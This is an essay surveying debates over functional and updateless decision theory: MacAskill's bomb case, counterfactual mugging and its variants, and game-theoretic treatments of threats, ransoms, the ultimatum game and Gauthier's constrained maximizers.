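The best-known objection to FDT is in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019). In its example, you must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The Left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

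According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left and burning. If your decision procedure's output were "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb, and you would have saved $100. If you value your life at $10 billion, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a hundredth of a trillionth of a dollar, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you know exactly what each act will lead to, you should choose the one with the best outcome.

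A reader points out in the comments on MacAskill's article that the case needs one repair. If the predictor simulated you in front of a Left box with no bomb and no note, you can follow the policy "Left if there is no bomb, Right if there is". She will foresee that you take the empty Left box and leave the bomb out. If you find a bomb anyway, you know that she made a mistake, and you can pay the $100 and live, which is consistent with FDT. The conflict arises only if she predicted what you would do on seeing the bomb, and *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* restates the case that way.

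Restated this way, Bomb is a purer example of counterfactual willingness than the hitchhiker case. A hitchhiker who is willing to pay nearly always has to, but someone who is willing to take the Left box with a bomb in it almost never has to, because the predictor foresees the choice and leaves the bomb out. The objection is about the one time in a trillion trillion when the predictor is wrong and the bomb is there.

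Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories in the same comments, doesn't find the advice bizarre. He argues that because the story includes the predictor's error rate, we know how people come to be in this position, and we should judge a way of choosing by how it does across all the ways things could have gone. MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities would have you eat an avocado sandwich because you once expected to prefer it, even after finding out that you prefer hummus. Demski has a good reply, which is that the policy "eat whichever I turn out to like" scores best by the earlier probabilities, so updateless agents eat the hummus. They depart from ordinary updating only where somebody has responded to what they would do. This answers the sandwich objection, but the bomb case remains a problem. Demski is asking which policy to have, while MacAskill is asking which act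 to perform, and those may be different questions.

Another defence is that you can't be sure you aren't the simulation. If you are, taking Left hurts nobody and saves the real person $100. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case you know you aren't the simulation. A simulation that cared only about itself would also have no reason to save somebody else's money. The defence therefore works only for agents who might be simulations and care about the originals, but FDT is supposed to apply to everyone.

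Bentham's Bulldog adds a case that casts doubt on the hitchhiker case too. Everybody falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes you only if she foresees that, thirty years later, you will cut off your own leg for no further benefit. She is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and waking up is very good for you. You have now been awake for thirty years. FDT favours cutting off the leg for the same reason that it favours paying the driver. Few people will agree. The cases differ because you owe the driver the money you promised her for saving your life, but you don't owe anyone your leg. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that moral feeling affects how people judge the hitchhiker. If it does, the popularity of paying is weak evidence for their theory.

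### When does a prediction depend on your reasoning?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* assumes that you and the predictor both depend on your decision procedure, and concludes that you must take one box. MacAskill doubts the assumption, because a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running anything like your decision procedure, so FDT should treat the connection as mere correlation and favour taking both boxes. He thinks most realistic predictors would be like this, so FDT would agree with CDT in most versions of the problem that was meant to support FDT.

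This example is a weak objection to FDT. If you know that the predictor looks only at nationality and that you are Scottish, your choice gives you no further evidence about what she predicted. EDT then also favours taking both boxes, and it is hard to see why anyone would take only one.

MacAskill's other examples are more troublesome. In one, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator is computing the negative of each sum, but if it has the opposite meaning, the two calculators are doing the same thing in different notation. MacAskill thinks no physical fact about the machines determines which description is correct. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether a predictor's model is running your procedure, so FDT gives no definite advice.

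He also describes a series of cases. In the first, a physical condition both inclines people to take one box and causes the million to be there. In later cases, the condition causes this through a simple device that detects it, then through a dim-witted observer, and finally through a shrewd predictor. FDT recommends taking two boxes at the start of the series and one at the end, so at some point a tiny change must reverse its advice.

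Bentham's Bulldog adds that even a good predictor will rarely run exactly your procedure. To apply FDT, you would have to know what her slightly different procedure would have produced in an impossible world where yours produced something else. Asking instead how well you would expect to do if you learned that your procedure had a certain output avoids impossible worlds, but turns FDT into updateless EDT. Suppose that a gene makes people want to smoke and also damages their health, though smoking itself is harmless. Learning that your procedure tells you to smoke would be bad news about your genes, so you would refrain, which is a mistake FDT was supposed to avoid. Counting only what you would learn about other procedures doesn't help, because we can change the example so that a machine checks for the gene and does the damage itself.

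Schwarz has a more technical version of the worry. When an agent supposes that a function has an output it can't have, it presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. The agent is then certain of both arithmetic and something arithmetic rules out, so its beliefs violate the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an existing theorem about rational preference applies to FDT as well as to CDT, but Schwarz points out that the theorem requires beliefs that obey those laws. Yudkowsky and Soares also haven't said whether supposing a different output in one problem changes the outputs in other problems. If it does, FDT could favour an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

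### Who does better?

Schwarz also doubts that people who follow FDT always do better, even over a lifetime. In his case Procreation, you are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, you would probably never have been born, and you would rather exist miserably than not exist. So FDT favours having children. A follower of CDT with the same father would also have been born, but would be childless and content.

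This objection is stronger than it first looks. In Newcomb's problem, followers of FDT can say that their *own* disposition filled the box. Here the father's disposition produces the good result, and the child bears the burden without contributing anything. The child is in a similar position to an agent who keeps cooperating with a copy that has already moved. An FDT agent can answer that the two choices are one choice, made twice by the same procedure, but that is the claim in dispute.

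Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory (FDT) does better than its rivals, but only on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. If we read "depends" in FDT's sense, FDT may well do better, but then we are assuming the theory in order to test it.

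Schwarz thinks a simpler way to build agents who cooperate is to make them care about one another. Suppose two prisoners who are copies of each other get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. If each cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, she wants to minimize the total. The total is ten years if she confesses, whatever the other does, and either two or ten if she stays silent, so silence is never worse. This is close to MacIntosh's proposal that people should change what they want, and it requires no new theory of choice. It doesn't get anyone the million in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz observes that such problems hardly ever come up.

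### A more modest version

Some of these complaints lose their force if FDT aims lower. A pragmatic version does without a general account of when two procedures are the same, and without impossible worlds. The agent works as follows:

1. Find the act that CDT favours, and what it is worth.
2. Look for processes elsewhere whose outputs match your own, perhaps after some relabelling, and estimate how likely each match is to be real.
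3. For each match, find the best way to behave if the other process would behave correspondingly. Allow for the chance that the match isn't real, in which case CDT's assumptions apply.
4. If the best of these beats CDT's act, do it. Otherwise do what CDT favours.

The two calculators match once we relabel the minus sign, and the agent doesn't need to know whether they are "really" the same. The agent also has no reason to worry about MacAskill's suggestion that its reasoning might match something in the US economy, since nobody has found such a match, let alone one that an agent could use.

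In Newcomb's problem, let *m* be the probability that the predictor is accurately tracking your reasoning, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the opaque box have nothing to do with you. Taking one box rather than two gains $999,000 if she is tracking you and loses $1,000 if she isn't, so taking one box is better if *m* is more than 1 in 1,000. This largely answers MacAskill's series of cases. The advice still reverses at some point, but the two choices have the same expected value there, as happens in any theory that weighs probabilities. An agent that could tell whether it was in the predictor's simulation would reverse again, taking one box if simulated and both if real.

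The modest version still has to distinguish a match from a mere correlation, such as the one between smoking and a gene. For predictors, it can do this by experiment. If we persuade a random half of the participants to become people who take one box, a real predictor's predictions will change, but the results of a gene test won't. But MacDermott and colleagues prescribe this same experiment for updateless CDT, so for predictors the modest version may need nothing beyond physical causes. For copies, the agent can see the match by comparing the code, but the comparison doesn't give it a reason to choose as though it were setting both outputs, which a causal decision theorist refuses to do.

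The modest version doesn't change the advice about the bomb either. Its defenders can say that the advice belongs to game theory. They can compare the predictor to a criminal who locks a company's files and demands $100, but who loses money on companies that refuse and therefore attacks only those she expects to pay. A company that never pays is almost never attacked, and its policy is still a good one even if she misjudges it and it loses its files. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that a disposition can be good to have even if it isn't rational to act on it, as Parfit said of the drug that drives off the robber. The comparison also leaves out a reason for real companies to refuse. A company that refuses and loses its files today may deter the next criminal, which would count in favour of refusing under CDT, but the last person in the universe has nobody left to deter.

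## Should you pay for a benefit that only another turn of events could have brought?

A hitchhiker who pays the driver has at least got out of the desert. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing.

A predictor who never errs or lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid had it landed tails. The coin lands tails. She then tells you the rules for the first time, tells you the result, and asks you to pay. You will never meet her again.

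Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, but after the toss, paying loses you $100. This conflict can arise even if the predictor is imperfect. If she is right about everyone with probability *q*, paying is worth 5,000*q* − 50 dollars before the toss and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *q*), so paying is the better policy if *q* is above 50.5 per cent.

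CDT and EDT favour refusing because they take into account that the coin landed tails. Updateless theories and FDT don't, so they favour paying.

### Where the benefit goes

In Newcomb's problem, people who are willing to take one box usually become millionaires, so they gain from the disposition they act on. But in counterfactual mugging, only people who have already missed the $10,000 pay.

Defenders of one-boxing sometimes say that you don't need to have committed yourself in advance, because taking one box shows that you were the sort of person for whom the predictor fills it. The same reasoning counts against paying here. Once the coin has landed tails, you do better if you were the sort of person who refuses, and refusing shows that you were.

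According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, people's answers depend on how the problem is described. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if the predictor made such offers regularly. But then even a follower of causal decision theory has a reason to pay, since paying today improves the chance of getting $10,000 next time. Nesov rules out this reason by having the predictor make the offer only once. Nearly everyone agrees that if you get the chance to commit to paying before the toss, you should take it, so the dispute is about people who never had that chance.

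### Reasons to pay

If you had heard about the offer in advance, you would have agreed to it. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* sets out the calculation that would have persuaded you and traces its two probabilities of one half to what you would have believed before the toss. You no longer have those probabilities, so anyone who appeals to what you would have agreed to has to explain why those probabilities should still guide you.

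One explanation is that news normally changes what we do only in ways we would have planned for. For example, someone who learns that they prefer hummus to avocado will choose the hummus sandwich. But if you refuse to pay the predictor, you depart from the plan you would have made for this news, even though you still want the same things.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying from a designer's point of view. An AI has to write a program that will face the predictor, and any money the program wins or loses will be the AI's. The millionth digit of pi, which the AI can't calculate, replaces the coin. The AI only has to decide whether the program will pay if asked. Choosing to pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI should write a program that pays.

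An agent that can rewrite itself is in the same position as this designer. If it follows CDT or EDT and expects to meet the predictor, it has reason to rewrite itself to pay. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when agents would keep their properties over time, and sketch some results for several versions of updateless decision theory. But a designer who already knew that the coin had landed tails would write a program that refuses, so this argument helps an agent already facing the predictor less.

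Side bets show the advantage of paying more clearly. Suppose you are someone who would pay, and before the toss you bet $5,050 on tails at even odds. If the coin lands heads, you get $10,000 from the predictor and lose your bet, leaving you $4,950 ahead. If it lands tails, you win your bet and pay the predictor $100, which also leaves you $4,950 ahead. Whatever bets a person who refuses to pay might make, someone who pays can make the same bets plus this one and finish $4,950 ahead of them whichever way the coin lands.

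This is a strong argument for being willing to pay if you know about the predictor before the toss. It doesn't apply to someone who first hears of her afterwards. Even if you won your side bet, you would still be $100 richer if you now refused to pay.

### Reasons to refuse

The simplest reply to all these arguments is that you made no commitment, wrote no program and placed no bet. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* points out that money paid to a friend is an investment in the friendship. You have no such relationship with the predictor, even if paying might feel like settling a lost bet with a friend.

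Nesov himself gives another reason for refusing: the other result of the toss isn't real. In the actual world, nobody was ever going to give you $10,000. People who refuse can admit that their attitude would have cost them $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but they don't think this matters, because the coin landed tails.

Opponents of paying won't be persuaded by the fact that people who pay do better on average, because the average includes what happens on heads, and the dispute is about whether that should count. Defenders of paying reply that we are working out how to make decisions *now*, before any coin has landed, and that paying is clearly the better plan from here. That is a good reason to become someone who pays, but it has less force for someone who first considers the question after seeing the coin.

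An agent might also care only about its own branch, the course of events it is actually in. Such an agent isn't obviously confused, and its attitude is easier to share when the stakes are larger. Suppose the predictor asks for your hand, and would have saved your life if the coin had landed heads. You might well have agreed to this beforehand, but you would be very tempted to keep your hand.

We also don't know which predictors exist. Another comment on Nesov's post describes a hypothetical one who gives $10,000 to everyone who would have refused to pay the first. If you have a chance *m* of meeting the first predictor and *n* of meeting the second, a policy of paying gains you 4,950*m* dollars on average and a policy of refusing gains you 10,000*n*. So even in advance, you should be willing to pay only if you are more than about twice as likely to meet the first predictor as the second.

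### Caring somewhat about the other branch

You can care about other branches to different degrees. Suppose the coin has landed tails, and you care *w* times as much about a dollar you would have had on heads as about a dollar you actually have. You will pay if *w* × $10,000 is more than $100, so *w* only has to be above 1 per cent. Paying in the original case therefore doesn't show whether you care equally about both branches or very little about the other one.

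Suppose the predictor would have given you only $101 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is still worth 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = 50 cents, so a fully updateless agent still pays. But you will pay only if *w* is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent, so anybody who cares noticeably less about the other branch than about the actual one will refuse.

Partial concern keeps you from turning down the best deals, but it doesn't make you consistent. Before the toss, you care about both branches equally, so you would accept the $101 deal. After the coin lands tails, you would want to back out. If you foresaw this, you would pay up to 50 cents to bind yourself to the deal.

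An agent's concern could also depend on who would have received the money. The agent might stop caring about its own interests in a branch once it learns that the branch isn't actual, but still care about other people's. It would then pay if the $10,000 would have gone to a hospital, but not if the agent would have kept the money.

### Two variants

LessWrong credits Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it with independently suggesting the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The predictor tosses a coin and tells you how it landed. Either way, she asks you for $100, and she then gives you $10,000 if she predicts that you would have paid had it landed the other way. Your possible policies turn out as follows:

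| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Always pay** | gain $9,900 | gain $9,900 |
| **Pay only on heads** | lose $100 | gain $10,000 |
| **Pay only on tails** | gain $10,000 | lose $100 |
| **Never pay** | nothing | nothing |

People who think only about their own branch, and so never pay, do worse there than people who always pay. This seems to show that what you would have done in the other branch can matter to you even if you don't care what happens in it.

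If you are the same sort of person whichever way the coin lands, your paying on heads is good evidence that you would have paid on tails, and in this version of the case the predictor rewards you for that. You can therefore pay for selfish reasons, as you might cooperate with a copy of yourself. Paying brings you nothing in the original case, so it doesn't follow that you should pay there too.

We can weaken this link between your choices by raising the price on tails to $200. You might then pay on heads and refuse on tails, because you have different information in each case, as the guard and the inmate did. Always paying still beats never paying, by $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. But an agent that evaluates each act separately can no longer count on making the same choice in both cases. The variant is therefore a good argument for choosing whole policies, at least when the policy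 benefits you in the branch you are in.

In Scott Garrabrant's variant, you draw a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and you may show it to another player. She then states the probability *p* that your card is high, and you lose *p*² dollars. She does best by stating her true belief, and she is very good at working out how you think. You play only once, and your card is low.

If you show your low card, *p* is zero and you lose nothing. But if you are someone who always shows low cards, she would have known that a hidden card was high, so you would have lost a dollar with a high card. You therefore lose 50 cents on average by always showing low cards. If you never show any card, she always says one half, and you lose 25 cents every time. Showing low cards only some of the time doesn't help either. If you show them with probability *s*, your average loss is 1/(4 − 2*s*) dollars,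 which is lowest when *s* is zero.

So the best policy is to lose 25 cents now to protect a secret you would have had if you had drawn a high card. Garrabrant prefers this version because the original can feel like a trick, whereas here you create the problem yourself by wanting to be able to keep secrets. People do something similar when they answer "no comment" although they have nothing to hide, but they usually expect to have secrets later. This game lasts only one round, so hiding the card is worthwhile only if you care about the high-card branch at least a third as much as your own.

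### Gains for yourself and gains for other possible selves

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of case in which choosing from an earlier standpoint is beneficial. In "all-upside" cases, the agent does better in the situation it is in, while in "mixed-upside" cases, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes are real. LessWrong lists Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker as all-upside and counterfactual mugging as mixed-upside.

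A reader objects that the gains go to other possible selves in both all-upside and mixed-upside cases. The reader thinks the cases differ because you would face the predictor's request for $100 whatever you were going to decide, whereas in an all-upside case a different decision would have kept you out of your present situation. Demski largely agrees. An all-upside commitment replaces some possible situations with better ones, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

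With the original prizes, a policy of paying is worthwhile if the earlier probability of heads was above 1 in 101. A fair coin easily meets this condition. However, some versions of the problem have no obvious earlier standpoint from which to judge. In *logical* counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. The digit might as well be random if you don't know it, but it could never have been different, and with more computing power you could have worked it out before she arrived.

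*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that a consistent agent would have to keep paying even after the digit became as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Yet hardly anyone would pay a predictor who said she would have rewarded them if the second prime number had been 4. Demski sees no clear way to distinguish the two cases. If an agent fixes its policy very early, it may not understand the problem yet, but if it thinks for too long first, it will already know the answer.

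How the predictor chose her question also matters. If she searches for complicated falsehoods and offers a reward if they are true, she will never have to give anyone anything. You should refuse to pay her even if you couldn't have told that the statement she chose was false.

All-upside cases don't raise these problems, because one policy is better whatever the odds. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is an example, if the choice is between always paying and never paying. Demski suggests that agents might need one method that handles such cases perfectly and another, with weaker guarantees, for the gambles.

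### Are policies and acts separate questions?

Perhaps both sides are right, because paying is the best policy even though refusing is the best act once the coin has landed tails. MacAskill similarly says that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

The 2026 essay that restated the bomb case in terms of commitment develops this idea by recommending that you make a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. It calls the study of what this covers "commitment theory" and treats it as separate from decision theory. You would pay the predictor out of loyalty to your past self, without having to believe that paying was rational. The proposal resembles McClennen's resolute choice, but it also covers situations you never thought about when you made the commitment.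 If you haven't made the commitment by the time the coin lands, the proposal gives you no reason to pay.

In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski argues against separating the two questions. Philosophers usually describe a decision problem by listing an agent's beliefs and the acts open to it. Demski thinks a description should also explain how agents could end up in that position. A decision problem in this sense specifies what happens to agents who use a given decision procedure. What happens can depend on what the procedure would choose in several situations, as it does when the predictor works out what you would do on tails.

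Some decision problems assume the agent has beliefs that are false for agents who use a particular procedure. In one such problem, a gene makes people want to smoke and also damages their health, so smoking is supposed to be a sign of the gene. But a follower of CDT smokes whether or not they have the gene, and if they know this about themselves, they can't believe that their own smoking is a sign of it. Demski calls a problem "calibrated" for a procedure if the agent's beliefs match what really happens to agents who use that procedure. It is unfair to criticise a procedure for doing badly in a problem where the agent using it has false beliefs.

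Counterfactual mugging counts as calibrated if the agent's beliefs only have to match the true probabilities given what it observes. If we then judge procedures by their average results, the best one pays. Demski also considers a stricter test, which requires beliefs to account for every occasion when the procedure is consulted, including those the predictor only imagines. An agent that passes this test must accept that it may be imaginary when it seems to see tails. It could then pay for the sake of the real agent without ignoring anything it has learned.

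An agent that reasons in this way has to be careful not to count the same benefit twice. Suppose the predictor asks for $101 on tails and would have given you only $100 on heads, so a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. On heads, she makes her prediction by running two simulations of you. If you think you are equally likely to be either simulation or the real person, paying seems to be worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. But this calculation counts the same $100 once for each simulation.

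Demski prefers the less strict test because it seems to cover more problems, though the two tests may turn out to be equivalent. Someone who separates the question of which procedure to choose from the question of which act is right could accept either test for procedures and still say that refusing to pay is the right act.

Demski answers that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal is a collection of parts that work together. Good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against one another. If you plan to pay and then conclude when the time comes that you should refuse, you are in conflict with yourself, and saying that you were answering two different questions doesn't resolve the conflict.

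Even so, Demski allows some agents to refuse. Under one test for conflict, a policy fails if a different one would have been better from the standpoint of every decision the agent might face. If you care only about your own branch, a policy of paying is better from the standpoint of heads but worse from that of tails, so refusing passes. Never paying in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma fails, because always paying is better from both standpoints. Refusing also fails in the original case if you could have placed the side bet beforehand, since betting and paying would have left you with $4,950 either way.

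Demski says this approach is unfinished, but it has a clear advantage over telling everyone to pay. Under it, agents are wrong to throw away money that they would have wanted in every branch, but they can decide how much they care about branches other than their own.

### Does the other branch have to exist?

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), by the same writer as the essay on commitment, looks at agents who had no time to commit themselves. Its example is an AI that somebody blackmails as soon as it is created. The essay argues that FDT's advice to such an agent makes sense only if we accept some unusual claim about reality, and it considers three:

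- Other branches exist, and your decision affects what happens in them.
- Your decision can make your present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead.
- You may be an abstract computation, which determines what happens in the physical world wherever someone runs or predicts it.

The second claim does not help in counterfactual mugging, because the coin would have landed tails whatever you were going to decide. The other two might help. If the heads branch exists, your willingness to pay gets somebody there $10,000. If you are a computation that the predictor consults when the coin lands heads, your decision may determine whether she hands over the money.

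But even if the other branch exists, you may not have a reason to pay. The person who gets the $10,000 is very similar to you but will never share it with you. Paying would be generous and would do a lot of good for $100, but a selfish person could still refuse.

You might also care about the other branch without believing it exists. The essay dismisses this as a "formal trick" because people don't care about things that they don't feel are real in some way. Wei Dai replies in the comments that the original proposal for updateless decision theory allowed for two possibilities. All mathematical structures might exist physically, or we might just have preferences about them, whether or not they exist. Other readers think no special view of reality is necessary. An agent can judge acts by whether they belong to the best strategy, just as it can use probabilities without believing that every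 possible outcome happens somewhere.

Dai also points out that the appeal to other worlds fails when the coin is a digit of pi. If all possible worlds exist, it makes sense to keep counting the ones you don't observe. But a world in which the digit is different isn't possible, and it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist. The essay's author suggests in reply that you can't check the whole calculation of the digit at once, so you might be an abstract computation of yourself that has the digit wrong. The real digit might be the winning one, and your willingness to pay would then bring in the money in the real world. With stakes of $10,000 and $100, you would have a reason to pay if you thought the chance that this was your situation was more than 1 in 101.

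## When does a response that is never called for change what others do?

Business rivals, kidnappers and trading partners want something from the people whose choices they forecast, unlike the predictors in Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. Their plans depend on how those people would respond, so they try to work it out. A response they expect can change what they do even if it never happens.

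### A threat to start a price war

Dora owns the only bakery in a small town and makes $100,000 a year. Leo is thinking of opening another. If he does, Dora can share the trade with him, and each of them would make $40,000 a year. Or she can start a price war, which would cut her profit to $10,000 and make Leo lose $20,000. She tells him she would start a price war.

If Leo believes Dora would cut her prices, he stays out, and she keeps her $100,000 without cutting them. But once he had opened, she would make $40,000 by sharing the market and only $10,000 by cutting prices, so she would share. Leo can work this out, so he opens.

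The game has a Nash equilibrium in which Leo opens and Dora shares, and another in which Leo stays out and Dora plans to fight if he opens. In the second, neither could do better by changing only their own plan, since Leo would lose $20,000 by opening and Dora's plan costs her nothing while he stays out. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection to exclude equilibria like the second. It requires, as in Dutta's coordination games, that a plan be the best one even at points the game never reaches. If Leo opened, fighting would not be Dora's best act, so her threat is not credible.

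In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten later gave another reason for discarding such plans. He supposed that players occasionally make mistakes. If Leo means to stay out but has a one in a hundred chance of opening by accident, planning to fight costs Dora an average of $300 a year compared with planning to share. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that rational agents lose nothing by making threats, because nobody has to carry them out, but this is true only if nobody makes a mistake.

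### Making the threat believable

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain by limiting their own freedom. Dora could leave $35,000 with a lawyer, who must give it to charity if Leo opens and she does not start a price war. Sharing the trade would then be worth only $5,000 to her, less than the $10,000 she would make by fighting, so Leo stays out. Dora spends only the lawyer's fee.

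The deposit works only if Leo hears of it before he decides and knows that Dora can't get it back. If he has already signed a ten-year lease, she has merely forced herself into a price war. Leo can use the same method against her. If he signs the lease first and makes sure she knows, she has no reason to leave a deposit.

Dora can deter Leo without making a price war certain. If Leo thinks she would fight with probability *t*, he expects 40,000(1 − *t*) − 20,000*t* = 40,000 − 60,000*t* dollars from opening, so he stays out if *t* is above two-thirds. She might raise *t* that far by handing control of her prices to a hot-tempered brother. Schelling discussed threats like this, in which a person creates a risk of disaster that nobody fully controls.

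He also observed that you have to carry out a threat when it fails, but a promise when it succeeds. If Dora's willingness to fight keeps Leo out, she never has to fight. But if your willingness to help with your neighbour's harvest gets you her help, you then have to spend a week in her fields.

### Refusing a small share

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People who care only about money should accept a single cent, so the subgame perfect result is that the proposer keeps $9.99.

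Someone known to refuse anything below $3 would get $3 from a selfish proposer and never have to refuse. In experiments the players are usually strangers, so the proposer has to rely on what people in general would do. Suppose 60 per cent of people would refuse $1 and nobody would refuse $4. Offering $1 earns the proposer an average of 0.4 × $9 = $3.60, and offering $4 earns $6. A selfish proposer therefore offers $4 to everyone. People who would have accepted $1 also get $4, because others would have refused $1.

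Frank, Gilovich and Regan, in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, describe an experiment in which John Carter and Michael Irons compared 43 economics students with 49 others. On average, the economics students would accept as little as $1.70, while the others wanted at least $2.44. As proposers, the economics students kept $6.15 and the others kept $5.44. (Proposers had won their role in a word game, so some may have thought that they deserved more.)

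Both groups offered about twice the average minimum that people in their own group would accept. They may have feared that the stubborn minority would refuse less, or they may just have wanted to be fair. The experiment can't show which, because either motive could lead to the same generous offer.

### Refusing a ransom

The criminal in the bomb case discussion who locks a company's files also has to judge which companies would refuse to pay. Suppose an attack costs her $20,000 and she demands $100,000 to release the files. She can expect to gain by attacking if the chance of payment is above one in five. The files are worth $500,000 to the company, so once she has locked them, refusing costs the company $400,000 more than paying. A company that expected no further attacks would pay.

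A company that will be in business for decades has to consider its reputation. Suppose criminals attack it every second year if it is known to pay, which costs it $50,000 a year on average. If it is known to refuse, they attack it only by mistake, once in a hundred years, which costs it $5,000 a year on average. A reputation for refusing then saves the company $45,000 a year. If one payment would destroy that reputation, refusing after a mistaken attack is worth the extra $400,000 it costs as long as the company expects to benefit from the reputation for about nine more years.

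This reasoning has a problem if everyone knows when the company will close. In its last year it has no reputation left to protect, so it would pay. Criminals know that, so refusing to pay the year before would not deter them in the last year, and the company would pay in both years. The same argument applies to each earlier year, back to the first. Selten described this problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), using a firm that faces a series of rivals like Leo. He accepted the logic but admitted that in the firm's place he would fight the early rivals anyway.

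David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a solution in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). Suppose criminals think there is a small chance that the company's owner would refuse to pay on principle, whatever the consequences. An owner without that principle then has a reason to refuse in the early years, because paying would reveal that she lacks it. Even a small chance can make it rational for her to keep refusing until the end is near.

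A company benefits from being willing to refuse a ransom only if criminals can tell it apart from companies that would pay. If they can't, they attack every company as long as more than one in five would pay. A company that refuses is then attacked as often as the others and loses its files each time. If more than four in five would refuse, the attacks stop, and the companies that would have paid are safe too. So an owner who would refuse, but whom criminals can't identify, helps protect other companies while risking her own files.

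### How well people must be able to read one another

Gauthier's constrained maximizers also depend on being recognised. *Morals by Agreement* works out how well they must tell one another from exploiters.

People meet in pairs. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets 1, and the victim gets 0. Two people who cooperate get *u*″ each, and two who don't get *u*′ each, where *u*″ is larger than *u*′ and both lie between 0 and 1. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers and the rest are exploiters. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained maximizer meets an exploiter, the exploiter deceives her with probability *q*. In all other meetings, nobody cooperates. The average payoffs are:

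- for a constrained maximizer: *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′
- for an exploiter: *u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′)

Both start from *u*′, which they would get if nobody ever cooperated. The constrained maximizer gains *u*″ − *u*′ whenever she meets and recognises someone like herself, and loses *u*′ whenever an exploiter deceives her. The exploiter gains 1 − *u*′ from each constrained maximizer he deceives. If we subtract *u*′ from both lines and divide by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′), we find that the constrained maximizer does better when

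*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)]

Suppose *u*′ is 1/3, *u*″ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers. The first term on the right is 2 and the second is 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 1 + 1/*r*, so *p* must be more than 11 times *q* if only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, and more than twice *q* even if nearly everyone is. The condition also gets harder to meet as the gains from cooperation shrink. If *u*″ falls to 1/2 and half the population are constrained maximizers, *p* must be more than six times *q*.

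*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds that people must be good at reading each other and must also know how good everyone else is at it, know that everyone knows this, and so on. Ann might be sure that Ben is a constrained maximizer, but he will cooperate only if he thinks she is one too. If she doesn't know how well he reads people, she can't tell whether he will cooperate.

If exploiters can never deceive anyone, *q* is zero and constrained maximizers always do better in Gauthier's model. But this advantage depends on their being able to exclude exploiters. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel 1993) describes three prisoners who can see one another's dispositions. Each does better by confessing, whatever the others do, and Level is certain to confess. Row and Column get 3 each if they stay silent, but only 2 each if all three confess, so they stay silent even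 though Level confesses. If Row became an exploiter, Column would confess too, and Row would get 2 instead of 3. Row therefore has good reason to be a constrained maximizer, but Level benefits from the others' silence without deceiving anyone.

### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They put 99 students in groups of three and told them that each would play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. If both players cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. The students first talked for half an hour and could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each student then went to a separate room, decided what to do in each game, and predicted what the other two would do.

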